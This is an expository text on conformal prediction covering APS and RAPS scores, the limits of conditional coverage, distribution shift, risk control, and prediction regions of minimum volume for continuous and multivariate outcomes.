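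### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction, the older method, uses all n labelled examples for both training and calibration. It gives the new input each possible label in turn and does the following:

1. Add the new input, with the candidate label, to the n labelled examples.
2. Train the model on all n + 1 examples.
3. Compute the scores of all n + 1 examples with this model.
4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is greater than α.

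Suppose three huskies weigh 20, 22 and 24 kg, three malamutes weigh 36, 38 and 40 kg, and a new dog weighs 25 kg. The model is the average weight of each breed, and a dog's score is the absolute difference between its weight and its breed's average.

With the label "husky", the new dog raises the husky average from 22 to 22.75 kg and gets a score of 2.25. Only the 20 kg husky has a higher score, 2.75, so the p-value is 2/7, or 0.29. With the label "malamute", the new dog lowers the malamute average to 34.75 kg and gets a score of 9.75, the highest of the seven, so the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14. At an error level of 0.2, the prediction set is {husky}.

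If the model were not retrained, the new dog would be 3 kg from the old husky average, while none of the six labelled dogs is more than 2 kg from the average for its breed. The method would reject both labels. That comparison is unfair because only the six labelled dogs were used to compute the averages.

Full conformal prediction removes this advantage by treating all n + 1 examples alike. When the candidate label is the true one, the examples are exchangeable, and so are their scores as long as the training procedure ignores the order of the data. The rank argument applies as before. Models trained with wrong candidate labels affect the set's size but not its coverage.

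The drawback is that the method trains a separate model for each candidate label of each new photograph. Four breeds and 1,000 photographs would require 4,000 models, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with 20,000 images would require 20 million. Versions that score each example with a model trained on all the others need n + 1 times as many. Continuous outcomes have infinitely many candidate values, so the method needs either a mathematical shortcut or a grid of trial values.

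Tibshirani and colleagues show that a procedure can depend on the order of the data and still have valid coverage, but the test would then have to go through every ordering, and there are 3,628,800 orderings of just ten examples.

Split conformal prediction needs only one model, and Angelopoulos and colleagues treat it as the special case of the full method where the score ignores the calibration data. However, it leaves fewer examples for training, which can make the sets larger. Cross-validation is a compromise that divides the data into several parts and scores each part with a model trained on the rest. Romano and colleagues could prove only that coverage with this approach is at least about 1 − 2α, or 80% for a nominal 90%, but in their experiments it was typically 1 − α or higher.

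### Valid scores and useful scores

The proof of coverage works for any score, including absurd ones. Suppose the engineer mistakenly uses p instead of 1 − p. The nine calibration scores are now 0.15, 0.38, 0.59, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. The eighth is 0.92, so the prediction set contains every breed with an estimated probability of 0.92 or less, and coverage is still 80%. Photographs A, B and C each get all four labels. If the classifier gives husky a probability of 95%, the set contains only the other three breeds.

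When the scores are pure noise, the sets are random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out. With nine calibration examples and α = 0.2, each of the four breeds has an 80% chance of being included, so the average set has 3.2 labels. If every example gets the same score, all p-values equal 1 and the method returns every possible outcome. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) concludes that regions from a bad score are useless but "never misleading". That is true of their average coverage, but an individual set could still mislead a user, for example by listing only the three wrong breeds for an obvious husky.

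Conformal calibration uses only the ranks of the scores, so 1 − p, −p and 1/p all give the same sets. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that when p is the true conditional probability or density, no method with valid coverage for all exchangeable data gives smaller sets on average than the score 1/p, whatever the sample size. When p is estimated, the sets are not guaranteed to be the smallest on average. Boman (2026) notes in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that researchers have proposed many scores but rarely studied how well they work.

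### The probability, APS and RAPS scores

The score 1 − p, often called the probability score, is the calibrated form of the single-threshold rule that Sadinle and colleagues studied.

Romano and colleagues proposed a score based on the cumulative rule, known as adaptive prediction sets or APS. It adds up the probabilities of all the labels that are more likely than the candidate, then adds a random fraction of the candidate's own probability:

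APS score = total probability of more likely labels + U · p,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. Without the random part, the score is the running total at which the label would enter the set. The scores of the four breeds in photograph A are then 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 and 1. Photograph C has scores of 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 1, with ties in random order. If calibration gave a threshold of 0.93, A would get two labels and C would get three, so the flat forecast would have the larger set.

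When the probabilities are correct, the random part makes the score of the true label equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the input. A threshold of 0.9 then gives the same sets as the randomised cumulative rule. When the probabilities are wrong, calibration adjusts the threshold until average coverage matches the target. For example, if sets must contain 93% of the estimated probability to cover 90% of the calibration labels, the threshold is about 0.93.

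APS can also return empty sets, but for the opposite reason to the probability score. If a perfect classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1, that label's APS score is U, which is above 0.9 one time in ten. At a 90% target, the set is therefore empty for a tenth of inputs. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) argues from this case that equal coverage at every input is a poor goal for very accurate classifiers. Angelopoulos and Bates later described a version of APS that always returns at least one label.

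The long tail of unlikely classes causes a more serious problem in practice. An ImageNet classifier gives tiny probabilities to hundreds of classes, and their order is mostly noise. If the true class is ranked 400th, APS can include it only by also including the 399 classes above it. When enough calibration images have their true class that far down, the threshold rises and many other images get huge sets.

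The 2020 paper's remedy, regularised adaptive prediction sets or RAPS, adds a penalty for labels low in the list:

RAPS score = APS score + γ · max(0, r − r₀),

where r is the label's rank, r₀ is the number of labels without a penalty and γ is the size of the penalty for each further place. With γ = 0.01 and r₀ = 5, the class in 400th place has 3.95 added to its score. Calibration images with such a low-ranked true class move to the top of the sorted scores, where they count among the permitted misses and no longer influence the threshold much. Setting γ to 0 gives APS.

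The researchers compared the scores on ImageNet with nine classifiers, using 20,000 images for calibration and another 20,000 for evaluation in each of 100 trials. The table below shows the average set sizes at 90% coverage for four of the classifiers. The column for fixed-size lists shows the size that top-k lists need to reach exactly 90% coverage when k is picked at random from two neighbouring values.

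| Classifier | Accuracy of top label | Fixed-size list | APS | RAPS | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.9 | 2.01 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.64 | 10.4 | 2.09 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.74 | 16.1 | 4.38 | 3.64 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.27 | 88.8 | 5.24 | 4.06 |

The scores ranked in the same order for all nine classifiers. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the set sizes are outdated, but the gaps show how much the score can matter when the model and the coverage are the same. APS did worse than even fixed-size lists. In the simulation by Romano and colleagues with true probabilities, the cumulative rule produced only slightly larger sets, which suggests that the noisy tail causes most of the difference here. A separate test with ResNet-152 and r₀ = 5 supports this, since raising the penalty γ from 0 to 0.01 cut the average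 set size from 11.2 to 3.9.

The probability score produced small sets partly because it often left out the true class on hard images. When ResNet-152 ranked the true class between fourth and sixth, the probability score's sets included it 23% of the time, compared with 68% for APS. The APS sets averaged 32 labels on those images, compared with 3 for the probability score. RAPS with γ = 0.01 included the true class for 70% of them, using about 10 labels.

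A less accurate model also makes the sets larger. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test images, the accuracy of ResNet-152 fell from 78% to 67%. After calibration on images from the new collection, RAPS sets still contained the true label for 90% of images, but their average size grew from 2.1 to 5.7 labels.

How a model is trained can affect set size more than the choice between APS and RAPS. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) tested models trained to produce small prediction sets. RAPS almost always gave smaller sets than APS, but APS with one of these models usually gave smaller sets than RAPS with a conventionally trained model.

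## Where the coverage guarantee stops

A conformal predictor can have 90% marginal coverage and still miss the true label for every hard input. Suppose the calibration data contain 900 sharp photographs and 99 blurred ones, and the true breed always scores lower in a sharp photograph than in a blurred one. For α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th lowest score (0.9 × 1,000 = 900), which is the highest score of any sharp photograph. The prediction sets then contain the true breed for almost all new sharp photographs and for no blurred ones.

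In an example from *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

The guarantee on average coverage limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that, for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. With δ = 0.1, the bound is zero, which is the coverage of the blurred photographs.

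A second bound is tighter when coverage varies little between inputs. If V is the variance of conditional coverage, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ)

or more. Colombo estimated V for four conformal methods on four datasets at a 95% target and got values from 0.007 to 0.015. At V = 0.01, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 65% or more, compared with 50% from the simpler bound. But these estimates are noisy, because the coverage at each input came from a handful of its nearest neighbours, about eight for the photograph collection CIFAR-10. If coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, estimates from eight neighbours would still have a variance of about 0.006. The measured values on CIFAR-10 were 0.007 and 0.008, so most of that variance could be sampling noise.

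### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

Guaranteed conditional coverage would protect the blurred photographs, but no useful method can provide it for all data distributions. Vladimir Vovk proves this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, building on earlier work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. With K classes, a method that has the guarantee must include each label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input, so its sets contain at least (1 − α)K labels on average, or 3.6 labels for four breeds and a 90% target. A method that ignores the photograph can match that average by returning all four breeds 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. For continuous outcomes, the expected length of the region is infinite.

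To see why, suppose two worlds differ only in the label of one photograph. The dog is a husky in the first world and a shiba inu in the second. The labelled data almost certainly don't include this photograph, so they are the same in both worlds, and the method behaves the same way. The method must include "shiba inu" in its prediction set at least 90% of the time in the second world, so it also does in the first. The same argument applies to every other breed.

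The argument fails for inputs that recur. If the only input is the dog's sex, for example, the engineer can calibrate on dogs of the same sex. It also fails if the user makes assumptions about the data. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every input when the noise is normal with constant variance. A credal set can also provide conditional coverage if it contains the true label distribution.

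Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. One crude way is to lower the overall error level to αδ. Even if all the misses then fall in one such subgroup, they are at most a fraction α of it. For 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, the method must therefore have 99.5% coverage overall. They proved that no method meeting this requirement gives essentially shorter regions on average. If the outcome is normal with a known standard deviation, the 99.5% regions are 43% longer than ordinary 95% regions. Protecting every subgroup of at least 1% makes them 78% longer.

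Coverage is hard to guarantee in every subgroup because some subgroups consist largely of misses. Suppose the input fully determines the outcome, but in a pattern so irregular that it looks like noise in any finite sample. Once the regions are fixed, each input is either always covered or always missed. If the missed inputs make up 1% of the population, combining them with another 9% gives a subgroup with only 90% coverage. To keep coverage at 95% in every subgroup of that size, the misses must not exceed 0.5% of the population. If a method can't distinguish this case from one with real noise, its regions must meet the same limit in both.

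### Coverage by class and by group

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within groups that the engineer names in advance. The engineer calibrates separately on each group, such as sharp and blurred photographs, and uses the matching threshold for each new input. The original proof then applies within each group. The engineer can calibrate the class thresholds described earlier in the same way, with each class as a group. The true class of a new photograph is unknown, so the method compares the score for "husky" with the husky threshold and the score for "malamute" with the malamute threshold.

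Calibrating each group separately requires more data. At an error level of 10%, each group needs at least nine calibration examples, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet need at least 9,000 in total. With so few examples per class, coverage would still vary greatly from class to class.

When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new input, and use the highest. They show that the results depend on the complexity of the collection of groups, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. The regions are close to the best of their kind when this number is small compared with the amount of data, but the method can do no better than the crude solution when it is more than about twice the number of labelled examples.

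For example, a patient might want coverage among similar patients, meaning all those within some distance in feature space. These groups have a VC dimension one higher than the number of features. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a useful guarantee of this kind would need at least 5,000 labelled examples.

Other methods aim for similar coverage across inputs without guaranteeing it. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) presents a method meant to equalise coverage across levels of the classifier's confidence and across ranks of the true label. Another approach gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input. In Colombo's experiments, this local weighting had marginal coverage of 93% to 94% at a 95% target, with about the same estimated variance as the ordinary method.

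Users can't check coverage at a single input, since they usually see only one outcome there. They can check it within groups, or separately for sets of each size, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. If sets with one label contain the truth only 80% of the time, for instance, a 90% average overstates how reliable those sets are. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls such evaluation a "key missing piece" in practice and provides software for it.

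### Coverage after one calibration

Marginal coverage is also an average over calibration sets, but an engineer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold. The coverage from that threshold may be above or below the target. For independent examples with no tied scores, it follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

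If we replace each score with the share of the population that has lower scores, the n calibration scores become n random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the kth smallest of these numbers, where k = n + 1 − l, so it follows a Beta distribution.

With n = 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so most calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. The standard deviation is about 3 points with 100 examples and 0.3 with 10,000. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, 2,491 examples are enough for coverage to be within one point of 90% with probability 90%, but getting within a tenth of a point takes 244,390.

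With very small calibration sets, the spread of coverage across sets can matter more than the average. The earlier example used nine scores and a target of 80%, so its coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. About one in five such calibration sets gives coverage below 70%.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee for this reason. A hospital whose calibration set gives low coverage doesn't benefit from higher coverage at other hospitals. Lowering the error level α slightly remedies this. With 1,000 calibration examples, an α of about 0.088 gives coverage of at least 90% for nine out of ten calibration sets. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives new proofs that, with high probability, the coverage of split conformal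 prediction for a given calibration sample is close to its target. These results still average over inputs, so they don't guarantee coverage for the blurred photographs.

### When the data change

The coverage proof requires the new score to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. This condition fails if the data change in a way that makes high scores more common. In the opening example, if a scratched lens raises the share of blurred photographs from 10% to 50%, coverage falls from 90% to 50%, even though the model and threshold stay the same.

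Weighted conformal prediction can correct this when only the mix of inputs has changed, which researchers call covariate shift. It weights each calibration example by how much more common its kind of input has become:

w(x) = (probability density of x in the new data) / (probability density of x in the calibration data).

The method then sets the threshold using the weighted scores, reserving some weight for the new example. Here each blurred photograph counts nine times as much as a sharp one. The threshold rises until the sets contain the true breed for all sharp photographs and about 80% of blurred ones, which restores 90% coverage overall.

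The guarantee assumes that the user knows the weights and that the label distribution for each input has not changed. Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because a few examples carry much of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 999 photographs are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones. Nor can weighting make up for a complete lack of relevant data. No calibration photograph resembles the thermal image, so the weight of the new example far exceeds the combined weight of the others, and the set contains every breed.

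When the data drift over time, the user can give more weight to recent examples. If wᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration example i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new example, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is 0.02 between each calibration example's distribution and the test example's, a 90% target guarantees at least 86% coverage. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, suggest giving lower weights to examples with large expected shifts. Because nobody knows these distances in advance, the bound is a reason to discount old data, but users can't calculate what coverage to expect from it.

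In a 2022 example, Angelopoulos and Bates compared two ways of setting the threshold on temperature forecasts from the Yandex Weather dataset, with a target coverage of 90%. The data changed abruptly when the forecasts moved to periods the model had not seen in training. A threshold based on a window of recent scores reached the target in steady conditions and recovered quickly after the change. A threshold based on all past scores did worse, with coverage below 90% even before the change. The example covers only one dataset, and the researchers chose the window with only a rough idea of how fast the data were drifting.

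Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the shift, but it has to observe the true outcome after each prediction. It then adjusts the error level for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the error level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses.

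The long-run miss rate is close to α for any sequence of data. The method returns every outcome if the error level falls to zero, so it cannot miss, and returns an empty set if the level reaches one, so it must miss. This keeps the level from ever moving far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the adjustments must nearly cancel over time. With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the miss rate over 10,000 predictions is within one percentage point of the 10% target.

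This guarantee applies to the average over time, so a method could meet a 90% target by returning the set of all outcomes nine times and the empty set the tenth time. The guarantee also depends little on conformal prediction. *Nothing Conformal about Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2024) shows that the method needs only sets that shrink as the error level rises. In its experiments, simpler predictors without conformal calibration matched conformal ones and sometimes outperformed them.

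Every remedy therefore relies on something beyond the calibration data. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists "knowledge-free robustness to distribution shift" as a common misconception about the field. Even the methods with the weakest assumptions require the user to choose which class of shifts to guard against.

### Controlling losses other than misses

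Counting misses is sometimes too crude a way to measure error. A program that marks the pixels of a tumour will almost never mark all of them, and a doctor may care more about the fraction it leaves out. Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss such as this fraction, provided the loss has a known maximum and never increases as the set grows.

Let λ be a setting that makes the sets larger as it rises, and let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The method uses the smallest λ for which

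R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. For B = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

The small correction accounts for the new example by assigning it the largest possible loss, B, since the condition can be rearranged as (nR̂(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α. Suppose we knew the new example's real loss and chose the smallest λ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 examples at or below α. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss would equal the expected value of that average, and so would be at most α. The method's λ is at least as large because it is chosen using B instead of the real loss, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss.

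Angelopoulos and Bates applied this to images of gut polyps, limiting the missed fraction of polyp pixels to 10% on average. The limit is again only marginal, so a program could satisfy it by finding nine in ten polyps completely and missing the rest. Like the coverage guarantee, the limit is also an average over calibration sets. Simeone and Romano describe a stricter version, risk-controlling prediction sets, that keeps the expected loss below the limit with a chosen probability over the calibration data.

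### What hypothesis testing adds

Viewing conformal prediction as a test of exchangeability explains both why it is so general and why it cannot guarantee conditional coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues use this view to derive three results from classical statistics.

Universality means that every method with valid coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal predictor with some score. Randomly shuffling any n + 1 labelled examples produces an exchangeable sequence, so a valid method can miss the last label in at most a fraction α of the possible orderings. A rule that rejects at most a fraction α of orderings is a permutation test, and conformal prediction consists of such tests. If the method also ignores the order of the labelled examples, it has the usual form with one score per example. A user who wants coverage for all exchangeable data therefore loses nothing by choosing a conformal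 method, but still has to find a good score.

The impossibility result depends on treating the prediction set as a test that rejects every label it excludes. Suppose someone replaces the true label with one drawn uniformly at random from all K labels. The probability that the set contains this random label is the average set size divided by K, so small sets must reject it often. But conditional coverage must hold even if the label at that input really is random, and in that case the set can reject it with probability at most α. The labelled data almost never include that input, so no test can distinguish the two cases, and the same limit applies to both. The average set therefore has at least (1 − α)K labels.

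The same reasoning explains why the score 1/p gives the smallest average sets when p is the true probability of the label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test most likely to detect a random replacement uses this score and breaks ties at random.

Tibshirani and colleagues give simpler proofs of universality and impossibility, which they present as known results. The optimality result is more recent, and they credit closely related theorems to Hoff in 2023 and to Koning and van Meer in 2025. Their universality proof relies on coverage for all exchangeable data, so it does not carry over directly to methods that are valid only for independent draws from one distribution.

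### Is marginal coverage useful?

The computer scientist Ben Recht argues that marginal guarantees are often not very useful, because people want to know about the case in front of them. Jessica Hullman summarises his criticism and replies to it in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024). Recht also objects that the guarantees apply to coverage but not to the width of the set. A 95% guarantee is valid with only two calibration points, but the resulting set contains every outcome.

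Recht also objects that acting on a prediction can change the data, which breaks exchangeability. He thinks that when decisions can be corrected later, as many can, using single predictions and then making corrections is nearly as good as making the best possible decisions.

Hullman accepts the limitations but not the conclusion. The guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval also applies to the method rather than the particular interval, and it depends on assumptions that users usually cannot verify. She thinks the value of a set depends on the decision and on what the user would otherwise have. Her example is a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions with help from a neural network. Instead of a conformal set, the doctor could see the network's top answer or a list of fixed length, but the conformal set has a coverage guarantee and its size changes with the case. It might also include a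 condition that a hurried doctor had overlooked. She adds that calibration by class and relaxed forms of conditional coverage partly provide what Recht wants.

The reply is strongest where the alternative is an uncalibrated list and mistakes are hard to undo. It is weaker for a patient from a group that the hospital never checked, since the guarantee allows the set to be wrong for everyone in that group. Hullman is unsure how much conformal sets improve on simpler lists, and suspects that their real value depends on how coverage responds to realistic changes in the data.

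## Regions and volumes for continuous outcomes

For a continuous outcome, such as a dog's weight, the calibrated threshold defines a region instead of a list of labels. The simplest nonconformity score is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. If calibration gives a threshold of q, the prediction region is the interval

f(x) ± q.

Suppose a model estimates weight from photographs. The calibration data are four puppies, with errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 kg, and five adult dogs, with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 kg. For α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth-smallest of the nine errors, 4 kg. An adult dog with a predicted weight of 40 kg gets an interval from 36 to 44 kg. A puppy with a predicted weight of 3 kg gets an interval from −1 to 7 kg, which is far too wide and includes impossible weights.

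The length of an interval also depends on the prediction at its centre. Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. A model trained on squared error predicts the mean, and the 90% interval centred there is 2.6 hours long. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.3 hours and is centred at 1.15 hours. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* bounds how much longer the classical interval can be than the shortest one, and proposes a method, EffOrt, that trains the model to minimise interval length.

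### Letting the width vary

One way to give puppies shorter intervals is to train a second model, σ(x), to predict the typical size of the error. The score becomes |y − f(x)|/σ(x), and the interval is f(x) ± qσ(x). If σ is 0.4 kg for puppies and 4 kg for adult dogs, the eighth-lowest scaled error in the example, q, is 1.25, so the puppy's interval is 2.5 to 3.5 kg and the adult's is 35 to 45 kg.

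Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe two weaknesses of scaled residuals. When the noise is the same everywhere, estimating σ adds variability and makes the intervals longer. More seriously, σ is fitted to errors on the training data, which f was fitted to make small. If f is a large neural network, it may have almost no training error, and σ then learns little about where new errors will be large.

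Their alternative is to estimate the ends of the interval directly by quantile regression. To estimate the quantile at level τ, a model minimises the pinball loss, which is

τ(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.95, the pinball loss for predicting too low is 19 times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount. Raising ŷ slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for each outcome above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for each outcome below it, so the total loss is lowest when 95% of outcomes are below ŷ. A 90% interval runs from the estimated 5% quantile, l(x), to the estimated 95% quantile, u(x).

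These estimates can be wrong, so conformalised quantile regression calibrates them with the score

max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The score is positive when the true value is outside the interval and negative when it is inside. If the estimated quantiles for an adult dog are 35 and 44 kg, a true weight of 46 kg scores 2 and a true weight of 40 kg scores −4. The final interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. A threshold of q = 1.5 widens the dog's interval to 33.5–45.5 kg, and q = −1 narrows it to 36–43 kg.

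In a simulation where the noise varied with the input, intervals with a 90% coverage target had average lengths of 2.91 for absolute residuals, 2.86 for scaled residuals and 1.99 for conformalised quantiles. Romano and colleagues then compared the methods on 11 real datasets, with 20 random splits of each. They divided the outcomes in each dataset by their mean absolute value, so a length of 1 equals the typical size of an outcome.

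| Model | Absolute residuals | Scaled residuals | Conformalised quantiles | Uncalibrated quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 2.23 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.49 |

Every calibrated method in the table had coverage close to 90%. The uncalibrated quantiles covered 92.6% with random forests and 88.5% with neural networks. Calibration made the intervals shorter even though it left less data for training. One likely reason is that a negative threshold can shrink intervals that are too wide. Another is that the researchers could tune the quantile levels for length without losing the coverage guarantee.

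With the ordinary version, most misses may fall on one side of the interval. Calibrating each end separately limits misses above and below to 5% each, but it increased the average interval length for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58.

Intervals that miss equally often on both sides are not the shortest when outcomes are skewed. For the waiting time, the 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.05 and 3.00 hours, which gives a length of 2.94 hours, compared with 2.3 for the shortest interval. *Distributional conformal prediction* (2019) estimates the whole distribution of the outcome, compares intervals from the quantile at level b to the quantile at level b + 1 − α, for b between 0 and α, and takes the shortest. For the waiting time, the shortest interval has b = 0.

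### Why shape matters

Even the shortest interval can be much longer than necessary. Suppose an outcome comes with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shortest 90% interval runs from −3.64 to 3.64 and is about 7.3 long. Two intervals, each covering the middle 90% of one distribution, run from −3.82 to −2.18 and from 2.18 to 3.82, with a total length of about 3.3. The single interval is longer mainly because it includes the gap between the peaks, where outcomes almost never fall.

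If the distribution is known, the smallest region with a given coverage is a density level set, which contains all outcomes whose probability density is above some threshold. We can build it by adding the densest outcomes first, as we would add the most probable labels first to a label set. If the density has a single peak, the level set is an interval.

In practice, the density has to be estimated. A conformal method can use the negative of the estimated density as its score, but the resulting region's volume can be far from the minimum if the estimate is poor.

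### Several outcomes at once

Shape matters more when the model predicts several outcomes together. *Volume-Sorted Prediction Set* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a drug whose side effects are worse when it works well. A separate interval for each outcome produces a box, which includes unlikely combinations such as a strong effect with no side effects.

Suppose the two outcomes are normal with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A box with 90% joint coverage must cover each outcome at least 90% of the time, so both sides are at least 3.29 long and the area is at least 10.8. The smallest 90% region is a tilted ellipse with an area of 6.3.

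An ellipsoid requires an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each error varies and how the errors vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, ‖Σ^(−1/2)(y − f(x))‖, which is the length of the error after rescaling it by its typical size in each direction. *Recent Advances in Conformal Prediction* (Bach, 2025) presents this score as the extension of scaled residuals to several outcomes. If the outcomes are normal and the model has the correct mean and covariance for each input, the score has the same distribution at every input, so one threshold gives equal coverage across inputs.

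Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, also learn the shape of the region. They use norm balls of the form

‖M(x)(y − f(x))‖ₚ ≤ 1, where ‖u‖ₚ = (Σ|uᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The matrix M(x) stretches and tilts the ball, and p controls its shape. The ball is an ellipsoid at p = 2 and approaches a box as p grows. In two dimensions it is a diamond at p = 1, and its sides curve inwards when p is below 1.

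The training loss is the logarithm of the volume the ball would have if it were just large enough to contain a fraction 1 − α of the training outcomes. When M is the same for all inputs, the loss for k outcomes is

k log R − log det M + log vₚ,

where R is the radius needed to contain that fraction and vₚ is the volume of the ball with M equal to the identity matrix and a radius of 1. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, even with p fixed. The researchers use gradient descent, which can stop at a solution that is only locally best. They first train f on squared error, then train M, and finally adjust everything together. Calibration afterwards changes only the radius.

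The table compares four kinds of region at a 90% target. The simulated data have four outcomes with skewed noise, and Taxi and scm20d are two of nine real datasets. The researchers took the kth root of each volume to adjust for the number of outcomes, k.

| Region | Learned | Calibrated | Simulated | Taxi | scm20d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | two quantiles per outcome | margin on every side | 7.63 | 3.48 | 3.45 |
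| Ellipsoid | f and one covariance matrix | radius | 6.57 | 3.42 | 2.64 |
| Local ellipsoid | f and a covariance matrix from nearby inputs | radius | 6.45 | 3.35 | 2.64 |
| Norm ball | f, M(x) and p | radius | 6.00 | 3.18 | 1.51 |

Taking roots makes the differences in volume look smaller. On the simulated data, the roots are 6.00 for the norm ball and 6.45 for the local ellipsoid, but the norm ball has roughly a quarter less volume. The real datasets gave 18 comparisons, nine at a 90% target and nine at 99%, and norm balls had the smallest average volume in 16 of them. In the two exceptions, the differences were well within the variation between runs.

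Norm balls are also less sensitive to outliers than intervals from quantile regression. In an experiment with a single outcome variable, Braun and colleagues replaced 7.5% of its values with an extreme value. The estimated 95% quantile then fell among the outliers, which stretched the interval. The norm-ball loss excludes the largest 10% of errors, so the outliers had little effect.

However, the researchers warn that aggressively reducing volume can harm conditional coverage. When one kind of input needs much larger regions than another, a method can lower the average volume by covering outcomes for the first kind less often. Nothing in the loss prevents this. The researchers saw no clear sign of the problem in a simulation with one input variable and one outcome, but that is limited evidence about problems with many input variables.

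A norm ball has a single centre, so it would also include the gap between two separate peaks. Luo and Zhou avoid this with a normalising flow, an invertible neural network g that transforms the outcomes for a given input into approximately standard normal values. The flow gives an estimate of the density,

p(y | x) ≈ φ(g(y, x)) · |det ∂g/∂y|,

where φ is the standard normal density and the determinant measures how much the network expands a small region around y. Outcomes that are packed closely together need more expansion.

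The method draws random normal values, maps them back to outcomes and keeps the K outcomes with the largest determinants. The prediction region is the union of balls of equal radius centred on these outcomes. To calibrate the radius, the method measures the distance from each calibration outcome to its nearest centre. It picks the K that gives the smallest average volume on separate validation data.

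This region only approximates a density level set, because the ranking uses the determinant and leaves out φ. Luo and Zhou argue that the random sampling accounts for φ, since it draws more points where φ is high. But if the outcome is exactly normal, the simplest flow is linear and the determinant is the same everywhere, so the ranking gives no basis for choosing which samples to keep. Luo and Zhou report smaller regions than earlier methods in their experiments.

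Flexible regions are harder to measure and use. The balls overlap, so their volumes can't simply be added. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) estimates volumes in several dimensions by random sampling. It also counts the convex pieces that make up each region, because having many pieces makes it much harder for a planner to find the worst case in the region.

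### Why no method can guarantee the smallest region

These comparisons are all experimental. A guarantee of small volume would be more useful, but Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets* that no method can guarantee both valid coverage and near-minimal volume for every distribution.

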